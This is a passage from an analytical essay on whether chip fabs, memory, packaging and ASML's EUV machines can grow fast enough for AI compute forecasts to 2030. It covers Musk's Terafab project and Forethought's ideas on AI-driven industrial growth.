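| Situational Awareness, by computing power | ×1.9–2.1 | ×1.4–1.6 |
| Situational Awareness, by wafers | – | ×2.1–2.3 |

Epoch AI's median needs surprisingly little new capacity because the industry grew so quickly between 2024 and 2026. If the chips have to be in place by the end of 2029 for a run in 2030, silicon has to grow by a factor of 1.44 a year. If chip efficiency improves by a factor of only 1.2 a year, silicon has to grow by a factor of 1.28 a year for the median and 1.5 to 1.8 for the essay's computing power.

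### Order cutoffs for 2030

The cutoffs for chips shipped by December 2030 fall three years after those for December 2027. The last column allows for half the ramp, assuming a ramp of one to two years for fabs and one year for packaging plants.

| Addition | Order cutoff for first output | Order cutoff allowing for half the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Logic fab in the United States | January–December 2026 | January 2025–June 2026 |
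| New memory fab | May 2027–June 2028 | May 2026–December 2027 |
| Logic fab at an existing site in Taiwan | February–August 2028 | February 2027–February 2028 |
| New packaging building in Taiwan | March–September 2028 | September 2027–March 2028 |
| Factory converted to packaging | December 2028–June 2029 | June–December 2028 |
| Packaging machines in a finished building | September 2029–January 2030 | – |

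TSMC therefore has to order most of the additional Taiwanese fabs for 2030 during 2027. It is already too late to order new American ones for that year. In October 2026, Wei said TSMC had sent a team to assess sites in Texas, according to the transcript in 张. A fab there would probably miss 2030 even if TSMC approved it immediately.

A growth rate that is unachievable for an early date can thus still be achievable for a later one. For example, a forecast might require chip production to grow by 65% a year from 2026.

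| Chips shipped by the end of | Production relative to 2026 | Order cutoff for a Taiwanese fab | Time left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | ×1.65 | February–August 2025 | none |
| 2028 | ×2.7 | February–August 2026 | none |
| 2029 | ×4.5 | February–August 2027 | 2–8 months |
| 2030 | ×7.4 | February–August 2028 | 14–20 months |

The supply of advanced wafers for AI will probably grow by less than half in 2027, and no fab ordered now can raise that growth to 65%. TSMC can still order the fabs needed for 2030, but it would have to make up for the slower years before. If production grows by a factor of 1.5 in both 2027 and 2028, about what the memory plants on order can support, it would have to grow by a factor of 1.8 in both 2029 and 2030 to reach 7.4 times the 2026 level.

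Companies also have reasons not to order so far ahead. Epoch AI's later essay *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies unsure of the returns will expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and decide after each one whether to continue. A tenfold step every two years gives growth of 3.2 times a year, the rate in Aschenbrenner's table, but one every three years gives only 2.2. Once each step needs new fabs, which take 24 to 30 months even in Taiwan, companies that want to take a step every two years must order the next one before they have seen the results of the last.

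### TSMC's revenue guidance

TSMC's AI forecasts show how much growth it has been planning for. In 2024 it expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year for five years, a rate Aschenbrenner called "glacial". During 2025 it forecast that AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-forties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, according to a summary by VectorShift. TSMC raised that forecast to the mid-to-high fifties in January 2026. By October, Wei thought even that might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

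The higher rate is close to the 1.65 that AI 2027 assumed for chip production, but it measures growth in revenue rather than in chips. Revenue is the number of wafers times the price per wafer, plus what TSMC earns from packaging. If revenue grows 57% and the price per wafer rises 10%, the number of wafers grows by only 43%.

Epoch AI made a similar correction in 2024, cutting the 50% forecast to about 35% growth in the number of GPUs because TSMC's operating margin had been rising by about five percentage points a year. The size of the cut is reasonable. If the margin rises from 40% to 45% while the cost of a wafer stays the same, the price has to rise 9%, so 50% revenue growth means 38% growth in wafers.

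Prices have risen faster than that. On TSMC's January call, an analyst at Arete Research estimated that the company's average wafer price had risen about 20% in both 2024 and 2025. Some of that increase came from selling a larger share of advanced wafers, so the rise for AI chips alone may have been smaller.

| AI accelerator revenue growth | Price per wafer rises 9% a year | Price per wafer rises 20% a year |
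|---|---|---|
| 55% | 42% more wafers | 29% more wafers |
| 59% | 46% more wafers | 33% more wafers |

TSMC's January guidance therefore implies that the number of AI wafers will grow by roughly 30% to 45% a year. That is comfortably above what Epoch AI's median requires, and it covers the lower part of the range needed for Aschenbrenner's computing power. To reach the upper part, TSMC would have to exceed its guidance, which Wei now thinks is likely. If chip improvements also multiply the computing power per wafer by 1.35 a year, computing power grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 a year.

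The guidance is a sales forecast, and TSMC has not committed to all the fabs needed to meet it. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei could not say in October whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for the previous three years of TSMC's capital spending, according to a calculation in Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*.

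In both forecasts, power runs short before chips do. Arranging power takes longer than building a fab, but cloud companies told Wei in January 2026 that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier.

### Capacity on order for 2030

The 2-nanometre family will supply much of the additional logic capacity. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, with other estimates as high as 140,000. If capacity grows by 70% a year, the rate TSMC presented for 2026 to 2028, it will reach 260,000 to 405,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, or 3.1 to 4.9 million a year.

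AI used between 650,000 and 1.05 million advanced wafers in 2026. Epoch AI's median forecast would raise this to between 1.1 and 1.8 million in 2030, which TSMC could supply from fabs already running or on order. The computing power in Aschenbrenner's forecast would require 2.3 to 6.2 million wafers. TSMC could also supply the lower figure from those fabs, but AI would have to take a large share of both N3 and N2 capacity. The upper figure exceeds all planned 2-nanometre capacity, so TSMC would have to order more fabs in 2027 and early 2028.

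Memory gives a similar result. If DRAM capacity grows 20% a year, it will roughly double between 2026 and 2030. If HBM output grew by a factor of 1.14 a year, ordinary memory would have plenty of room to grow too. If HBM output grew by a factor of 1.56 a year, near the top of the range for Aschenbrenner's computing power, it would take so many wafers that ordinary memory output would end 7% to 45% below its 2026 level. Keeping ordinary output flat would require total DRAM capacity to grow 21% to 24% a year. Memory makers have fabs due by 2029 and can still approve others, but their cutoff for doing so is earlier than TSMC's. These figures assume that HBM per unit of silicon stays constant. If it doubles by 2030, HBM output has to grow by a further factor of 1.19 a year.

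Packaging has the most time to expand. TSMC can start new buildings as late as mid-2028 and add machines to them until late 2029.

### ASML's output as a limit on late orders

ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that every leading-edge fab needs. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was preparing to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years, without new cleanrooms. According to Morningstar, this plan is why TSMC is confident that it can expand without serious bottlenecks.

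Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, even with the 30% capacity increase planned for 2028. It was looking for ways to expand further, and some customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and even 2030. In September it had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven.

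Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* cites JPMorgan analysts who said, after meeting ASML's finance chief, that the company was exploring how to make more than 110 EUV machines in 2028. Two increases of 30% multiply output by about 1.7, so if they bring output to 110, ASML made about 65 machines in 2026.

The wait for these machines can make the real cutoff earlier. If installation and qualification take 7 to 24 months, as in Arizona, a fab that has to produce by August 2030 would need its first tools between August 2028 and January 2030. Some owners reserve tools 18 to 24 months ahead, which in this case would mean between August 2026 and July 2028. A company that waits until 2028 to order a Taiwanese fab could therefore finish the building in time but have no machines to install.

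*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks' second-hand notes on an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, allows a rough estimate of the total number of EUV machines. It gives about 70 new machines a year, rising to 100, and a total of about 700 by 2030, which implies roughly 275 at the end of 2025. With ASML's newer plan, and 110 to 143 machines in 2029, the total would reach 645 to 678 by the end of that year, growing about 25% a year. If leading-edge logic output grows at the same rate from about 3.3 million wafers in 2025, it reaches about 10 million in 2030.

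| Forecast for 2030 | Wafers AI needs | Share of 10 million | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | 1.1–1.8 million | 11–18% | Feasible with plants running and on order |
| Situational Awareness, by computing power | 2.3–6.2 million | 23–62% | Upper part needs new orders, with time to place them |
| Epoch AI, top of range | 6.8–11 million | 68–110% | Fab cutoff still open, but probably too few machines |
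| Situational Awareness, by wafers | 19.2 million | 192% | Out of reach without far more machines |

The estimate of 10 million wafers could be wrong by a wide margin. Newer processes send each wafer through EUV machines more often, which lowers output per machine, while faster machines raise it. Memory makers are also buying more EUV machines. Even so, supplying the 19.2 million wafers in Aschenbrenner's table would take nearly twice the estimated total and leave none for phones or computers. ASML's next generation of machines, called High-NA, will not help much by 2030, because TSMC plans to start using them only that year.

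## Plans and models that need fabs built much faster

A growth scenario that has missed its order cutoff can still come true if someone builds the plant it needs unusually fast. Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies are building in Texas, could meet its target date only if it were built as fast as fabs in Taiwan. Some theories of AI-driven growth require much faster construction, with the number of factories doubling every year at first and every few weeks later.

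### Terafab's targets and what exists so far

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a joint venture of Tesla, SpaceX and his AI company xAI. The Real Deal (2026) puts the cost at $20 billion and describes the first stage as a research fab of 2 million square feet in Austin. Fortune (2026) gives the planned size of the main plant, in rural Grimes County, as 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor space of the world's largest building. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, the site will make, package and test both logic and memory chips, and its first phase will probably use Intel's 14A process.

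Terafab's staff have informally told equipment makers that they want to produce 1 million wafers a month after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. About 700,000 of these would be memory wafers, which would rival Samsung's estimated DRAM capacity. The other 300,000 or so would be logic wafers. That is about 3.6 million a year, slightly more than the world's supply of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers for 2025's chips.

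Getting enough lithography machines would also be a problem. The world had roughly 275 EUV machines at the end of 2025 and made about 3.3 million leading-edge logic wafers that year, or 12,000 per machine. At that rate, Terafab's logic lines would need 300 machines, nearly three times the 110 or so that ASML may make in 2028. The logic lines may need fewer, because memory makers own some of the 275 machines and output per logic machine is therefore higher than 12,000. But Terafab's memory lines would probably need EUV machines too.

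Even this output would fall far short of what SpaceX and Tesla expect to need, which is enough chips each year to draw more than 1 terawatt of power. They give no date for this. At Aschenbrenner's figures of 35 H100-sized chips per wafer and about a kilowatt per chip, 3.6 million wafers would yield chips drawing 126 gigawatts, about an eighth of a terawatt.

The budget is also small for the target. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, gives $119 billion for all phases, including $55 billion for the initial buildout. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) puts the first phase at just over $16.8 billion. TSMC's original plan for Arizona cost $600 million for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity. At that price, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for 28,000 wafers a month, and $119 billion would buy about 200,000. Memory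 capacity may be cheaper, and the target may include phases beyond the $119 billion, but the target is about five times what $119 billion would buy at TSMC's price.

Most of the project is still only planned. In its May filing for a share offering, SpaceX called Terafab a "general framework" with no binding commitments, according to Electrek (2026). Terafab AI, the company applying for tax limits on the site, told the state that it would decide on each later phase only after building the previous one. The company lists four phases in one school district alone. If each took two years to build, the fourth would be finished at the end of 2034.

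The first phase, the only one that counts as capacity on order, is under way. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reported the groundbreaking on 3 December. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) had described poured concrete foundations at a Texas site in September, but these probably belonged to the research fab in Austin. The companies have also begun to buy machines. Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* reports that the machine could stand idle after delivery until builders finish the experimental facility.

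### The 2028 target

On 20 October Musk said the target for volume production at the main plant was the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the date "highly aspirational", with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. The target falls 19 to 25 months after the groundbreaking. The table shows when Terafab would reach volume production if it took as long as other fabs.

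| Pace | Months from start of construction | Volume production at Terafab |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's target | 19–25 | July–December 2028 |
| TSMC, Kaohsiung third phase (planned) | at most 24 | by December 2028 |
| Average American fab of the 2010s | 30 | June 2029 |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 42–44 | June–August 2030 |

The order cutoffs lead to much the same conclusion. With an American lead time of 44 to 55 months, a fab that starts volume production in the second half of 2028 needs a firm decision between December 2023 and April 2025. Musk announced Terafab almost a year after the later date. With a Taiwanese lead time of 24 to 30 months, the cutoff falls between January and December 2026, so Terafab's first phase could just meet it.

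Terafab has got through the early stages quickly. Texas Scorecard's *SpaceX Requests Tax Break for Chip Manufacturing Facility* reported, before the state's review in June, that SpaceX had not yet submitted any of the required permits. The company broke ground about half a year later, whereas Exyte allows 14 months for permits and design in the United States. Some of the paperwork may be continuing during construction.

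Terafab's schedule leaves very little time for the later stages. TSMC's first Arizona fab received its first tools 20 months after construction began. At that pace, Terafab's first tools would arrive in August 2028, leaving at most five months to install and qualify them. TSMC took 22 to 24 months to do this at its first Arizona fab and hopes to take 7 to 11 months at its second, with a process it has run for years.

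The research fab could save time if engineers use it to qualify the process while builders finish the main plant. But its first EUV machine isn't due until mid-2027. If the research fab then takes as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab did, it will be ready between April and June 2029, after the main plant's target date.

Even meeting the target would add little to chip supply in 2028. If the first phase spent its whole budget on logic, started volume production in October 2028 and ramped up steadily to 28,000 wafers a month over 18 months, it would make about 7,000 wafers by the end of 2028. A cautious forecast would include no output from Terafab before mid-2029, and 2030 seems more likely.

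### TSMC's reply and the October talks

TSMC's chief executive, Wei, was sceptical when an analyst asked about Terafab on TSMC's April call. He said repeatedly that there were "no shortcuts" and gave his usual times for building and ramping a fab. Counted from December 2026, construction would finish between December 2028 and December 2029, and the fab would reach full output between December 2029 and December 2031. The analyst had asked how TSMC would win back Musk's business, so Wei had an obvious reason to stress the difficulties. He also pointed out that Tesla and Intel were still TSMC's customers.

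By October, Wei was discussing a partnership. He confirmed that TSMC was exploring whether it could use Terafab's capacity, according to the transcript in 张. He said that several arrangements were possible, but that TSMC would have to operate the fab.

TSMC lacks finished cleanrooms, so a building that somebody else pays for could appeal to it. TSMC could bring a process already in production and engineers who know it, which would remove much of the risk in Musk's plan. If the building were ready for tools in August 2028 and the next stage took the 7 to 24 months seen or planned in Arizona, volume production would start between March 2029 and August 2030. It isn't clear how TSMC's involvement would fit with the plan to use Intel's process.

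TSMC's own plans in Texas are slower. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) describes the company's application for a site in the next county, with most of the spending on tools budgeted for 2030. TSMC may be in no hurry there, but the 2031 date is consistent with an American lead time of 44 to 55 months, which would end between July 2030 and June 2031 if counted from November 2026.

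Musk says ASML and other suppliers have agreed to speed up deliveries to Terafab. Faster deliveries could help his schedule without increasing the world's supply of chips. ASML already expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, so sending a machine to Texas early probably delays a delivery to another chipmaker. An experienced chipmaker would also have put the machine to use sooner than Terafab will.

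### Three feedback loops and the plants they need

Musk's schedule relies mainly on people building faster. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has examined what might happen if AI systems and robots did the work. Its paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops in which better AI helps produce even better AI.

In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms used to train and run AI. Better algorithms get more out of existing chips, so a scenario that relies on this loop alone needs no new plants and has no cutoff date for ordering them. Most of the acceleration in AI 2027 comes from this loop. A shortage of chips could still slow the loop, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

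In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which TSMC can make on existing lines. Even if AI cut the two or three years of design work to nothing, a prototype run followed by a production run would still take more than seven months, at 16 weeks each from wafer to shipped chip. Chip technology also includes better manufacturing processes, which often require new machines or fabs.

Of the three loops, only the chip-production loop inherently needs new fabs. In this loop, AI and robots build more plants, which make more chips, which run more AI. Forethought uses the term "full-stack intelligence explosion" for what happens if all three loops operate. It estimates that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, could rise by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching physical limits.

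80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says that AI chip production already doubles roughly every year. That is a little faster than the growth of 1.85 times a year that Epoch AI's data imply, and much of the growth so far came from shifting wafers and memory from other products to AI. Once AI uses most of the suitable capacity, growth at that rate will require new plants.

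Forethought's essay *The industrial explosion* (2025) describes how fast physical production might grow. AI first directs human workers, which could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories double in number about once a year using today's physical technology. Much later, machines that build with atomic precision might copy themselves in days or weeks. In the podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and how natural resources might limit it.

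According to the essay's forecast, the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doubling time drops below a week after about two years. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, this takes about ten years. One reader objected that such ratios should depend on how intelligent the designers are, so the real range may be wider.

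If fabs have a lead time of L and capacity doubles every d, the fab capacity on order has to be 2^(L/d) − 1 times present capacity. With a lead time of 2.5 years, doubling every week would require about 10³⁹ times present capacity to be on order, which is impossible, so lead times have to shrink along with doubling times.

Forethought's yearly doubling applies to robots and factories in general, and fabs are among the slowest factories to build. So robot numbers could double for a while even if chip production didn't keep up, but each new robot would need chips.

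### Why lead times might fall

Rules, working habits and caution account for much of the time it takes to build a fab. Exyte's schedule for an American fab is twice as long as its schedule for a Taiwanese one, although both fabs use the same machines. An American builder with AI engineers and enough skilled workers could presumably come close to the Taiwanese schedule without any new technology.

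Robots might shorten construction further. Exyte estimates that construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. At 35 million hours and a 40-hour week, finishing in 24 months takes about 8,400 workers, and finishing in 13 months takes about 15,600. Finishing in six and a half months would take about 31,000 workers, or about 7,400 robots working nonstop at a human pace. Six and a half months is optimistic, because that many workers might get in each other's way and some jobs have to wait for others.

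AI could also help after construction, as it already does when TSMC validates new tools.

Delays caused by caution may be the easiest to remove, since they depend on money. SK Hynix, for example, brought its Yongin schedule forward by 12 years once demand rose.

Advanced AI could make delays in building fabs far more expensive. 80,000 Hours supposes that a chip costing $2 an hour to run could do the work of a human knowledge worker and earn $20 or even $200 an hour. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month produces about 700,000 H100-sized chips monthly. At $20 an hour, one month's output of chips would earn about $10 billion every month, half the price of a typical fab. Prices would fall as more chips arrived, but a company that expected to earn anything close to that would pay for night shifts and start building before it was sure of the demand.

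In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab, a company would have to be 71% sure of the demand before building if the fab's yearly income were $8 billion, but only 33% sure if it were $40 billion.

### What extra labour cannot shorten

Building fabs faster doesn't increase the supply of EUV machines. On ASML's present plans, the world's stock of them grows about 25% a year to the end of 2029. AI might help ASML and its suppliers raise output, but they would have to expand their own factories first. A forecaster who shortens a fab's schedule therefore has to shorten its suppliers' schedules too.

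Qualification has a minimum length because engineers learn from finished wafers. ECIA puts manufacturing time at 12 weeks or more, including assembly and test. If engineers have to see the results of one test run before starting the next, two runs take at least five and a half months. Extra staff can't make the machines process a wafer faster, but AI might find the right settings in fewer runs, and better measurements during production could reveal some faults early.

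Once the fab is in production, its customers still wait about 16 weeks for finished chips. Fabs can push a few urgent wafers ahead of the others, but they can't give every wafer priority. Spare machines would shorten the queues, but the fab is unlikely to have any while machines are scarce.

Energy could set another limit. A reader of *The industrial explosion* argued that a self-copying factory powered by solar panels cannot double in less time than its panels take to supply the energy for making the copy. If that takes a year, weekly doubling would require another source of energy, or factories and panels that take about one fiftieth as much energy to make.

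### A worked example

The table starts with Exyte's American schedule of 38 months and adds the time between finishing the plant and starting production. Comparing Exyte's figures with VerWey's gives about six months for this in the United States and eight in Taiwan. The table then switches to the Taiwanese schedule and halves the time for construction and for permits and design, the two stages that depend mostly on labour. The last row assumes that both stages take no time.

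The table shows the fastest steady growth a company can achieve if it has as much capacity on order as it has running. The last column shows how much it would need on order, as a multiple of its present capacity, to double its capacity every year.

| Schedule | Permits and design | Construction | Finished plant to production | Total months | Growth per year | On order to double every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
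| United States | 14 | 24 | 6 | 44 | ×1.21 | 11.7 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 8 | 27 | ×1.36 | 3.8 |
| Taiwan, labour stages halved | 3 | 6.5 | 8 | 17.5 | ×1.61 | 1.7 |
| Labour stages take no time | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | ×2.83 | 0.6 |

Moving from the American schedule to the halved Taiwanese one of 17.5 months raises possible growth from 21% to 61% a year, close to the 65% that AI 2027 assumed for chip production. Adding six months for half of a one-year ramp lowers possible growth to 42%.

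The supply of EUV machines limits growth more than construction speed does. If the stock of machines grows 25% a year and each machine processes the same number of wafers as before, leading-edge output can grow no more than 25% a year, however fast fabs are built. Moving from an American to a Taiwanese construction schedule would then raise possible growth only from 21% to 25% a year, and halving the Taiwanese schedule would add nothing until ASML could deliver more machines. The supply of AI chips could grow faster for a few years if chipmakers shifted wafers from phones and computers to AI.

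Weekly doubling, in the last row, also looks out of reach for anything like today's fabs. Even if permits and construction were instant, eight months of qualification would require having nearly 30 billion times present capacity on order. This doesn't refute Forethought's theory, because Forethought expects such speeds only from a completely different way of making things.

In practice, shorter lead times would matter most for late orders for 2030. Logic wafers for chips that ship by December 2030 have to be finished by August 2030. With the halved schedule, a company could order the fab as late as about March 2029, instead of between February and August 2028. AI systems and robots would have to be ready to speed up permits, design and construction from spring 2029.
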